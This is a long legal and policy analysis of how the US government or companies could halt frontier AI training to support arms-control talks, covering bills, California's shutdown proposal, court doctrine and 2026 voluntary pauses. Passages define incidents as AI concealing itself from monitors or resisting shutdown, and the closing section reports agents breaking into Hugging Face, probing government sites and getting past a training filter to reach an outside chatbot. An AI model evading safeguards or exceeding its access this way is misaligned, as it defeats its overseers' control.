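- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
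- loss of control, which includes a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission.

Under the bill, events during structured testing do not count as incidents, and neither does the opening of talks with China. Officials who wanted a halt might still look for an incident at every developer, since a system can meet the definition of loss of control without hurting anyone. But each order must be proportionate to the incident, and the actions the bill names are stopping inference, cutting off users and shutting the system down, none of which clearly covers training a successor.

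A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

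The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, better describes the work a halt would have to cover. It sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts such a run, even if it never sells the model. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using a model internally, and hire an outside auditor to check that they followed it.

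The FRONTIER Act's standards are about danger. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The bill also defines an "imminent catastrophic risk", but a government using a power based on that term would still need evidence of danger. It could not halt a training run merely because the run would upset a negotiation.

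The bill would also let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, and any change would need at least 180 days' notice. A halt needs a threshold that falls as training methods become more efficient.

According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July, and no further action had been recorded by early September. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lori Trahan, a lead sponsor of the bill, published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but that no new text had followed a week later.

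*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, describes a pause on advanced AI development that would not require an incident to trigger it and would last until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. A person who evaded the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

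This bill comes closest to imposing a standstill, but its pause would end when the agency finished its rules, regardless of the state of the talks. Companies might be free to restart in the middle of negotiations, or the pause might continue after the talks had collapsed. The bill would also permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Lawyers could argue for years about whether existing models already fit that description.

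None of the three bills had become law by early December, and all will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first. President Trump could veto any new version in the next Congress. His veto is less of an obstacle to a diplomatic halt than to ordinary regulation, because a president who wanted to halt developers would presumably sign a bill that let him.

### California's proposal

California may act sooner than Congress. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom's office published recommendations for a state power to order immediate shutdowns in an emergency and for independent testing of models during training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also calls for a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

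The shutdown plans would extend to companies' internal work. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that companies would have to prepare with their cloud providers to halt training and disable autonomous agents, as well as restrict access. Outside experts would regularly test the plans to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing they used for automated research.

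However, California could order a shutdown only if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power would apply when a company refused to contain the problem itself. A developer that cooperated might therefore never receive an order.

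California also cannot conduct American diplomacy. In 2000, the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business in Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions. A California order openly meant to influence talks with Beijing would face the same objection. The federal government could ask California to use a safety power at a convenient moment, but a judge would ask what danger justified the order.

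The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January. However, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting.

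A separate proposal for a California ballot initiative would come closer to licensing. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*, a state commission would certify AI companies annually and could revoke their certifications. Companies would also have to give notice before expanding a model's capabilities, and the commission could delay the expansion in limited circumstances.

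### The federal review before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary process for the government to examine companies' frontier models before release. Section 3(c), as Perez quotes it, states that the section does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer covers the development of models as well as their release. It does not cancel powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

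Trump nearly abandoned even a voluntary review. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that he canceled a signing ceremony in May about three hours before it was due to start, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. David Sacks had reportedly warned him that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Since the White House hesitated over a voluntary review to protect the lead over China, it seems unlikely to ask Congress for a compulsory halt unless the president's view of the talks changes first.

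The detailed framework for the review was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and says it was unclear which models it covered or whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could matter in arms-control talks, since a rival might want its own experts to examine an American model.

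| Measure | What it depends on | Does it reach internal training? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing | Not clearly | In a House committee in late November |
| FRONTIER Act | A developer's size and a model's risks | Yes | Sponsor's revised text still awaited in late November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Passage of the law | Yes | Introduced in September; lapses on 3 January unless passed |
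| California shutdown power | Evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control | Yes | Recommendation only |
| Executive Order 14409 | A company's consent | Only if the company agrees | Signed in June |
| Federal review framework | Not public | Not public | Unpublished in mid-October |

### Few laws anywhere contain a duty to stop

Other AI governance instruments share this gap. Perez examined forty from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what a company must preserve or when it could restart. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure. The rule covers how companies design a system but doesn't specify who may press the button or when.

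Perez focuses mainly on stopping systems that are already running, so his count probably overstates how much existing law would help halt development. He also studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped the system but didn't, the missing element was mostly technical for AI agents and mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms. Two language models coded the incidents, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. A diplomatic halt would mostly face the legal problem, because the companies know how to stop their own training runs.

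### Drafting a standstill law

A standstill law could make the negotiation the trigger for a halt. The president would certify to Congress that formal talks on limiting AI had begun with a named country, and that further frontier training would undermine them. He would not have to claim that anyone's model was dangerous. Congress could also require reciprocity, so that the halt continued past its first month only if the other country had stopped comparable work. This would protect the American lead, but the other country could then end the American halt by restarting its own work.

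The FRONTIER Act's method of counting operations is a good starting point for defining the covered work because it includes reinforcement learning. The statute would need a much lower ceiling that officials could reduce within days. It should also restrict the use of existing models to automate AI research. Companies would still need to serve customers, fix security flaws and test for safety, though some would be tempted to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

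The law should cover developers according to how much computing power they use, not their sales. Under the Kill Switch Act's revenue test, a rich start-up with no product could keep training while its competitors had to stop. Perez recommends an emergency power to order stops at the infrastructure level. Giving data-centre operators a legal duty during a halt could also catch a developer that officials had overlooked. Military projects are harder to deal with. If the law exempted them, Beijing would see American development continuing, and if it covered them, the Pentagon would probably oppose the bill.

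The two older laws suggest a limit of 80 or 90 days. The halt would then end unless both chambers voted to renew it, under rules guaranteeing a prompt vote. The president could not extend it alone, as he can with a national emergency. A rival could stall the talks until the vote, but it would have more reason to stall if the halt had no end date, so a deadline is probably the smaller risk.

Court review could come before the order took effect, as it does under Taft-Hartley. The Kill Switch Act puts review afterwards because an out-of-control system has to be stopped before a court can hold a hearing. Delaying a diplomatic halt by a few days would do little harm, and an early ruling upholding the order would show the other government that it was likely to survive.

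Penalties would have to outweigh the value of getting ahead during the halt. The Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day, or $1.8 billion over 90 days. A developer might pay that for a model that competitors who stopped work could not match. Personal liability for executives, or a ban on selling any model trained in breach of the halt, would be harder to treat as a business expense.

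Congress could also reduce the companies' resistance by paying some of their costs, such as rent on idle chips and researchers' wages. At $2 per chip per hour, a million idle chips would cost about $4.3 billion over 90 days. Congress would pay less if companies switched most of those chips to serving customers. Lost profits are much harder to estimate, and a statute could exclude or cap them.

Existing instruments cover the restart after a halt least thoroughly. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve a model's weights after an order, but has no procedure for lifting the order. A standstill law should set one restart date for all companies and let them save their unfinished training runs. It should also specify what happens if the talks succeed, because the halt might otherwise expire before Congress had written the agreed limits into law, and companies could then train the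 models that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

### Could a president abuse the power?

A president could open token talks with a friendly country as an excuse to halt an industry that had annoyed him. He could also threaten a halt to get something unrelated, or exempt a company whose owners supported him. In a Cato Institute post, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits, and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. The administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 and the history of the 1970 Act, which was used to impose controls long after Nixon's 90 days were over, are reasons to take the risk of abuse seriously.

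Several safeguards in the current proposals would also work in a standstill law. The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress on each order, and California's plan would require an investigation after each one. The best protection may be to require that every order cover all developers, because a president could then not use the law to target an enemy or exempt a friend. Congress could also list the countries whose talks would qualify and forbid officials to use information collected under the law for any other purpose.

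Not passing a law would not remove the danger of abuse. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without settled rules, the government deals with companies case by case through back channels and is likely to overreach in a crisis. Anthropic made a similar point when it objected to the June directive. According to Perez, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

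The safeguards would mean little if a president could ignore them and use the Defense Production Act instead. Congress could prevent this by making the new statute the only authority for halting domestic AI development. It did something similar for wiretapping in 1978. Under Justice Jackson's test from the steel seizure case, a president who then relied on another authority would be acting against the will of Congress. But a president who could not meet the new law's conditions would have no other legal way to order a halt, even if the other government was ready to stop.

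## Could companies defeat a halt in court or make the state pay?

Whichever law a president used, somebody would probably sue within days. A company could ask a court to block the halt, or it could obey and sue for compensation. A suit to block the halt is the bigger threat to a negotiation, because a judge can suspend a government order within two or three weeks. A compensation claim can take years and leaves the order in force.

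### Who would sue, and how quickly

The leading developers might not be the first to sue, because they want government contracts and export licences. Anthropic negotiated over the June 2026 directive instead of suing. Businesses that depend on the developers may have less reason to hold back. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. The plaintiffs were mainly companies that sold services to the rigs, according to the law firm Jackson Walker (2016), and they won an injunction 15 days after suing. A firm that rents out chips or a start-up with a half-trained model might bring a similar suit against an AI halt. States that lost jobs and tax revenue might sue too.

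The plaintiffs would ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends a government action while the case continues. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), they must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour them. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court let the Navy continue sonar training that threatened whales, partly because it deferred to officers who said the training was essential. In a case about a halt, the government would file similar statements from its negotiators, and a judge would take them seriously.

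Companies could probably prove irreparable harm. Lost money usually doesn't count, because a court can award it later, but the federal government is immune from most claims for damages. The case would therefore depend mainly on whether the halt looked lawful.

A win for one company might not free the others. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably can't issue injunctions that protect people who haven't sued. One developer could resume training while its competitors were still barred from it, and they would hurry to file their own suits. The Court left open whether a judge can cancel an agency's order for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them.

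### Did anyone authorise the halt?

The companies' best claim is that Congress never gave the government the power to halt AI development. They would rely on the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had used its authority over power-plant emissions to push electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Court held that the agency needed clear authorisation from Congress to restructure the energy market, and that it had none.

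Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to AI licensing, given that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. A complete halt would be more drastic than licensing. The government could also rely less on its own reading of the statute than it once could, because *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation.

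The pandemic ban on evictions is a close parallel to a halt on AI development. In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped landlords across the country from evicting most tenants who could not pay. It relied on a statute that let it take measures it considered necessary against disease and gave fumigation and pest extermination as examples. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021 because it expected Congress to speak clearly when granting so much power.

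By then the ban had lasted almost a year. A trial judge had ruled against it in May but suspended her ruling during the appeal. In June, when the ban had only weeks left to run, the Supreme Court left it in place. A president who expected to lose eventually might still get a halt of several months this way, though Chinese negotiators could also see from the rulings that it might not last.

The government's best reply is that courts give presidents more room in foreign affairs. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), an American company was charged with selling machine guns to Bolivia after President Franklin Roosevelt had banned such sales to help end a war. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and described the president's foreign-affairs power very broadly. But Congress had authorised that ban by resolution. A president who used the Defense Production Act to stop training in Texas would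 have no such resolution, and I would not expect most of today's justices to treat diplomacy as a substitute for one.

### Did officials have good reasons?

Even an agency with clear authority must explain its decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can cancel a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Mark and Scher quote the Supreme Court's standard, which an agency fails if it relied on "factors which Congress has not intended it to consider". The Defense Production Act does not mention diplomacy, so a court could cancel the halt if the agency honestly explained that it was meant to support international talks.

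A court could also block the halt if the government's explanation for it were dishonest. In 2019, the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the Commerce Department's stated reason, enforcing voting rights, appeared contrived. If officials called the halt a safety measure while the president touted it as a concession to Beijing, the companies would quote the president to argue that the safety reason was a pretext.

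The government could avoid some of this review by acting under the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. Companies could then argue mainly that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Mark and Scher also point out that rules on military or foreign affairs need no public comment period. Skipping that period would save months, but the agency would still have to give reasons.

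### The drilling and gas-export pauses

The drilling moratorium failed even though the Interior Department could suspend an activity that posed an unacceptable risk of serious or irreparable harm (Schiff 2010, *Administrative law and the Deepwater Horizon disaster*). (Schiff was writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property owners.) Judge Martin Feldman found that officials had not explained why a blowout at one well made all the other deepwater rigs dangerous. Several experts the department had cited also said they had never endorsed a blanket six-month ban.

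In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana barred officials from enforcing a moratorium on drilling in water deeper than 500 feet and gave them 21 days to report how they had complied. The Center for Progressive Reform objected in *Judge’s Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) that he had ignored the emergency and Congress's wish to suspend drilling when the environment was at risk. That is a serious criticism, but an appeals court also declined to restore the moratorium.

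Interior Secretary Ken Salazar issued a new drilling moratorium on 12 July, 20 days after the injunction, with a longer explanation and a different definition of the rigs it covered. He lifted it in October, ahead of schedule. The government therefore got most of the pause it wanted despite losing in court.

A gap of 20 days would matter more in AI, because a developer that had saved its unfinished training run could restart quickly. With 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% efficiency, it could complete about 7 × 10²⁵ operations before a second order arrived. To prevent this, the government would need its best explanation for the halt ready on the first day.

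The 2024 pause on gas exports shows how little a company may gain from winning in court when it needs a licence. In January 2024, the Energy Department stopped approving new exports of liquefied natural gas to countries without a US free-trade agreement while it updated its studies of the public interest. Sixteen Republican-led states sued. According to the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Federal Court Halt Ban on LNG Exports*, the government argued that the court lacked jurisdiction, that the states had no standing and that a pause was not a final decision anyone could challenge.

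Judge James Cain ruled for the states on 1 July, less than two weeks after the hearing. He called the pause "completely without reason or logic", the West Virginia Record reported. But Paul (2024) found it unclear how anyone could enforce the ruling, and faster approvals were unlikely, according to a report in Fortune (2024). The suit became moot and ended after President Trump reversed the pause, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

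Cain could order the department to end its pause, but that order did not grant anyone a permit. If AI developers needed licences to train models, a regulator that lost in court could still take months over each application. Without licensing, an injunction against the halt would let a developer resume training at once.

### Is training a form of speech?

No court has decided whether training a model is speech protected by the First Amendment. Brookings sees a "good (though untested)" argument that a company has a right to train on data it lawfully obtains. Rinehart relies on 1990s court cases about encryption software, which the government then treated as a munition.

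Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle without an export licence. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The ruling never became binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should also consider what the code does when a computer runs it. A third court applied that approach in 2001 and upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for copying DVDs.

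These cases help a researcher who wants to publish training code more than a company that wants to run it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. A halt could forbid only large computations and leave everyone free to publish code.

The companies could answer that the First Amendment also limits restrictions on the tools of speech. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used. People write with AI models, so a ban on making better ones might burden their speech too. This argument is weaker if existing models stay on sale, since users would keep the tools they already had.

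*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) suggests that the government could win even if training counted as speech. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American operations or lose access to US app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, a week after hearing the case. It assumed that the law affected speech but applied a fairly lenient test, because Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million Americans, a reason unrelated to what anyone said on the app. The justices also gave substantial weight to the government's judgement about national security.

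The reason for a halt would be similarly neutral, since officials would not care what the new models might say. But the TikTok law was an act of Congress aimed at a foreign owner, and ByteDance could have kept the app running in America by selling it. Judges might defer less to a president who acted alone against American companies.

Restricting research papers would be far riskier. A ban on publication is a prior restraint, and Mark and Scher explain that the government must show the ban would prevent "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government met that standard in 1979, when a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. Mark and Scher also warn that a moratorium on development could resemble a prior restraint if the First Amendment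 covers AI. A speech claim would probably defeat a ban on publishing results but not a halt on large training runs.

### Due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. Companies could argue that a halt was so unreasonable that no procedure could justify it, but courts uphold economic regulation if it has any rational basis, and avoiding an arms race would almost certainly count as one.

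A claim about procedure is more likely to succeed. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Barack Obama's order to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, even though the order concerned national security.

The government could reply that it owes individual hearings when it makes a finding about a particular company, but not when it sets a general rule. A halt defined by a compute threshold looks like a general rule, while one that named ten companies would look more like ten separate decisions. Even if the companies were owed hearings, these could come after the halt began. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let inspectors shut dangerous mines immediately because the owners could get a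 prompt review.

Vague wording may cause more trouble than the lack of a hearing. Due process also requires criminal laws to be clear about what they forbid, and violating a Defense Production Act order is a crime. An order against "advanced AI development" would invite a challenge, while one that set a limit in computing operations and listed the permitted work would be much safer. None of these claims is likely to end a halt permanently, because officials can usually correct the problem by rewriting the order or holding a hearing.

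### Gold mines and building plots

If the halt survived in court, companies could still claim that it was a taking, a government act that deprives an owner of property to such a degree that the Constitution requires compensation. They would normally bring the claim in the Court of Federal Claims, which could award money but not lift the halt.

The 1942 order that closed America's nonessential gold mines comes closest to a halt order. Owners had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. They kept their mines and machinery, and the smallest mines were exempt. The order lasted almost 33 months, and the government later estimated its possible liability at $30 million to $60 million.

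In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing to the owners of gold mines closed by a wartime order. The government wanted to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. It had not occupied the mines and had no use for the gold. The Court accepted this purpose even though fewer miners than hoped moved to the mines that needed them. The ruling came 13 years after the order ended, so a company could not count on a takings claim to pay its bills during a halt.

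The government could not rely on this case alone, because courts would not be as lenient during peacetime arms talks. The justices stressed that war "makes demands which otherwise would be insufferable", and that temporary economic losses were small compared with the lives lost in war.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a temporary ban on all economic use of land is not automatically a taking that requires compensation. A planning agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the water. The Court said judges must consider the property as a whole, including its future, and that land recovers its value when a temporary ban ends. It also feared that a duty to pay would make officials rush their planning. Negotiators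 could make the same argument about their talks.

The majority did say that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, argued that the owners' loss was the same as if the government had leased their land for that period, which it would have had to pay for.

### Applying the *Penn Central* test

Courts decide most such claims with a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). Judges consider the economic impact on the owner, the interference with the expectations on which the owner invested, and the character of the government's action. In *Penn Central*, the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it, and the Supreme Court found no taking because the owner could still run the station profitably.

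If a halt stopped training for six months but let companies keep selling access to their existing models, a developer with sales of $40 billion a year would still take in about $20 billion during the halt. It could also use some of its training chips to serve more customers. It would lose the profits it hoped for from a new model, but courts rarely compensate such speculative losses. Investors expected new models, but they also invested while people were openly discussing pauses. Perez notes that more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers called in July 2026 for an ability to slow the work.

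The companies' best argument is about the character of the halt. The Takings Clause is meant to stop the government from making a few people pay for something that benefits everyone, and a halt would put the cost of a diplomatic effort on perhaps ten companies. The claim would still very probably fail, because each company's loss would be too small compared with its whole business.

Idling entire data centres would give companies a stronger claim. At $2 per chip per hour, idling a million chips for six months would lose about $8.8 billion in rental income. Chips also age, so unlike land, they would not recover their value when the halt ended. If a chip lasts five years and its rental price falls 30% a year, it earns about a fifth of its lifetime rental income in its first six months.

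A loss of one-fifth is probably still too small to count as a taking. In 2011, the appeals court that hears most federal takings cases rejected a landlord's claim over an 18% loss, and said it knew of no case in which a court had found a regulatory taking for a loss below 50%. A large company would also have trouble showing that its losses threatened its survival. A small firm that had borrowed heavily to build its only data centre would have a better case, especially if the halt lasted more than a year.

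Companies' weak claim to compensation could become strong if the government took control of their data centres. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court required the government to compensate a coal company after it took possession of the company's mine to prevent a strike. Officials should therefore order the owners to stop the work, but should not run the data centres themselves.

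In *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a case arising from the Iranian hostage crisis, the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of Americans' lawsuits against Iran. It did not decide whether the suspension was a taking, and it left the company that sued free to seek compensation. A court could likewise uphold an AI halt as a bargaining tool and consider later who should pay for it.

### Which legal basis would last longest?

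No court has ruled on an AI halt, so the ranking below is a judgement based on these precedents. It assumes a six-month order.

| Rank | Legal basis | Chance of surviving in court | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new statute that names talks as a reason and sets a time limit | Good | Compensation claims if data centres sit idle |
| 2 | Export licences for model weights | Fairly good | Training by Americans can continue |
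| 3 | Defense Production Act orders that fill clusters with paid government work | Fair, if defence agencies need the work | The cost, and suspicion that the work is a pretext |
| 4 | Defense Production Act allocation, with evidence that training endangers infrastructure | Uncertain | A company can fix the danger and ask for release |
| 5 | Defense Production Act allocation for the sake of talks | Poor | No clear authorisation from Congress |
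| 6 | IEEPA | Poor | Little foreign interest in American data centres |
| 7 | The president's constitutional powers alone | Very poor | The steel seizure case |

A serious AI disaster would help the fourth option most, because it would give officials evidence of a danger that the Defense Production Act covers. A Supreme Court majority that exempted foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine would help the fifth and, to a lesser extent, IEEPA. A signed agreement with China would also help, as the one with Iran did in *Dames & Moore*. A ruling that training is fully protected speech would weaken every option that restricts training, including a new statute, because Congress can't override the First Amendment.

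## Could the companies stop by agreement instead of by order?

A president who expected a halt order to fail in court could ask the companies to stop instead. The companies could agree within days, without new legislation, and those that consented would have little reason to sue. A voluntary halt could also cover work that outsiders can't see, because each developer knows which of its own computing jobs are training. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days after a government request. But that was one company delaying one product, whereas a standstill would require every frontier developer to stop at once and trust the others to do the same.

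### Why each company would rather the others stopped

The table shows the problem for two companies. The numbers are invented and only rank the outcomes, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), with Company A's result first.

| | Company B stops | Company B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. A therefore continues whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A promise alone doesn't change this, but a penalty of more than 1 point for breaking it would make stopping the better choice whatever the other company does.

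A company that fears its own technology may rank the outcomes differently. Suppose each would rather stop with its rival than get ahead of it, so that the 4s become 2s. Stopping is then the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more likely than not to stop too. Anthropic claimed roughly this position in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. Even then, having more companies makes a joint stop less likely. If a company has nine rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all nine will is about 39%.

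The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause had no answer to this problem. Tens of thousands of people signed it and no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

Scientists have paused research voluntarily before. In July 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that spliced genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar as a success, but observes that commercial rivals rarely hold back, though scientific rivals sometimes do. The biologists had no shareholders, and most depended on public grants.

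### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, even if its competitors did not pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might seldom have such a lead.

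In July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Daily Brief counted more than 1,100 signatures on the day it appeared, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories argued that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace AI deliberately. They asked for the ability to slow down but did not promise to use it.

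Amodei called for an actual slowdown on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
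- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders check its work but doesn't slow it. The third step, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, has four levels for talks with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. Amodei would therefore negotiate a full pause last, whereas a standstill would have to begin before the negotiations.

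OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day. He wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to admit independent evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said Amodei was right. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of the plan. Agreeing in public was easy, but even the promise about evaluators proved hard to keep in full. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property.

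On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. None of its reported terms requires a company to stop anything. It could still be instructive to a president planning a standstill, because the main American developers all signed the same text 17 days after Amodei's essay.

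### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, a pause it announced on 18 August. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI also slowed other development and paused work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted.

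Anthropic announced a narrower pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where a model attempts tasks. The company released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, 9to5Mac reported.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said within days that it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI set no restart date and said it would resume training once confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September,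 it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is closer to what a standstill would require, because it applies to pre-training. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

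Anthropic's smaller-scale internal research continued and would make up for some of the delay, Amodei acknowledged in a note described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its reinforcement-learning, pre-training and inference teams, to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported.

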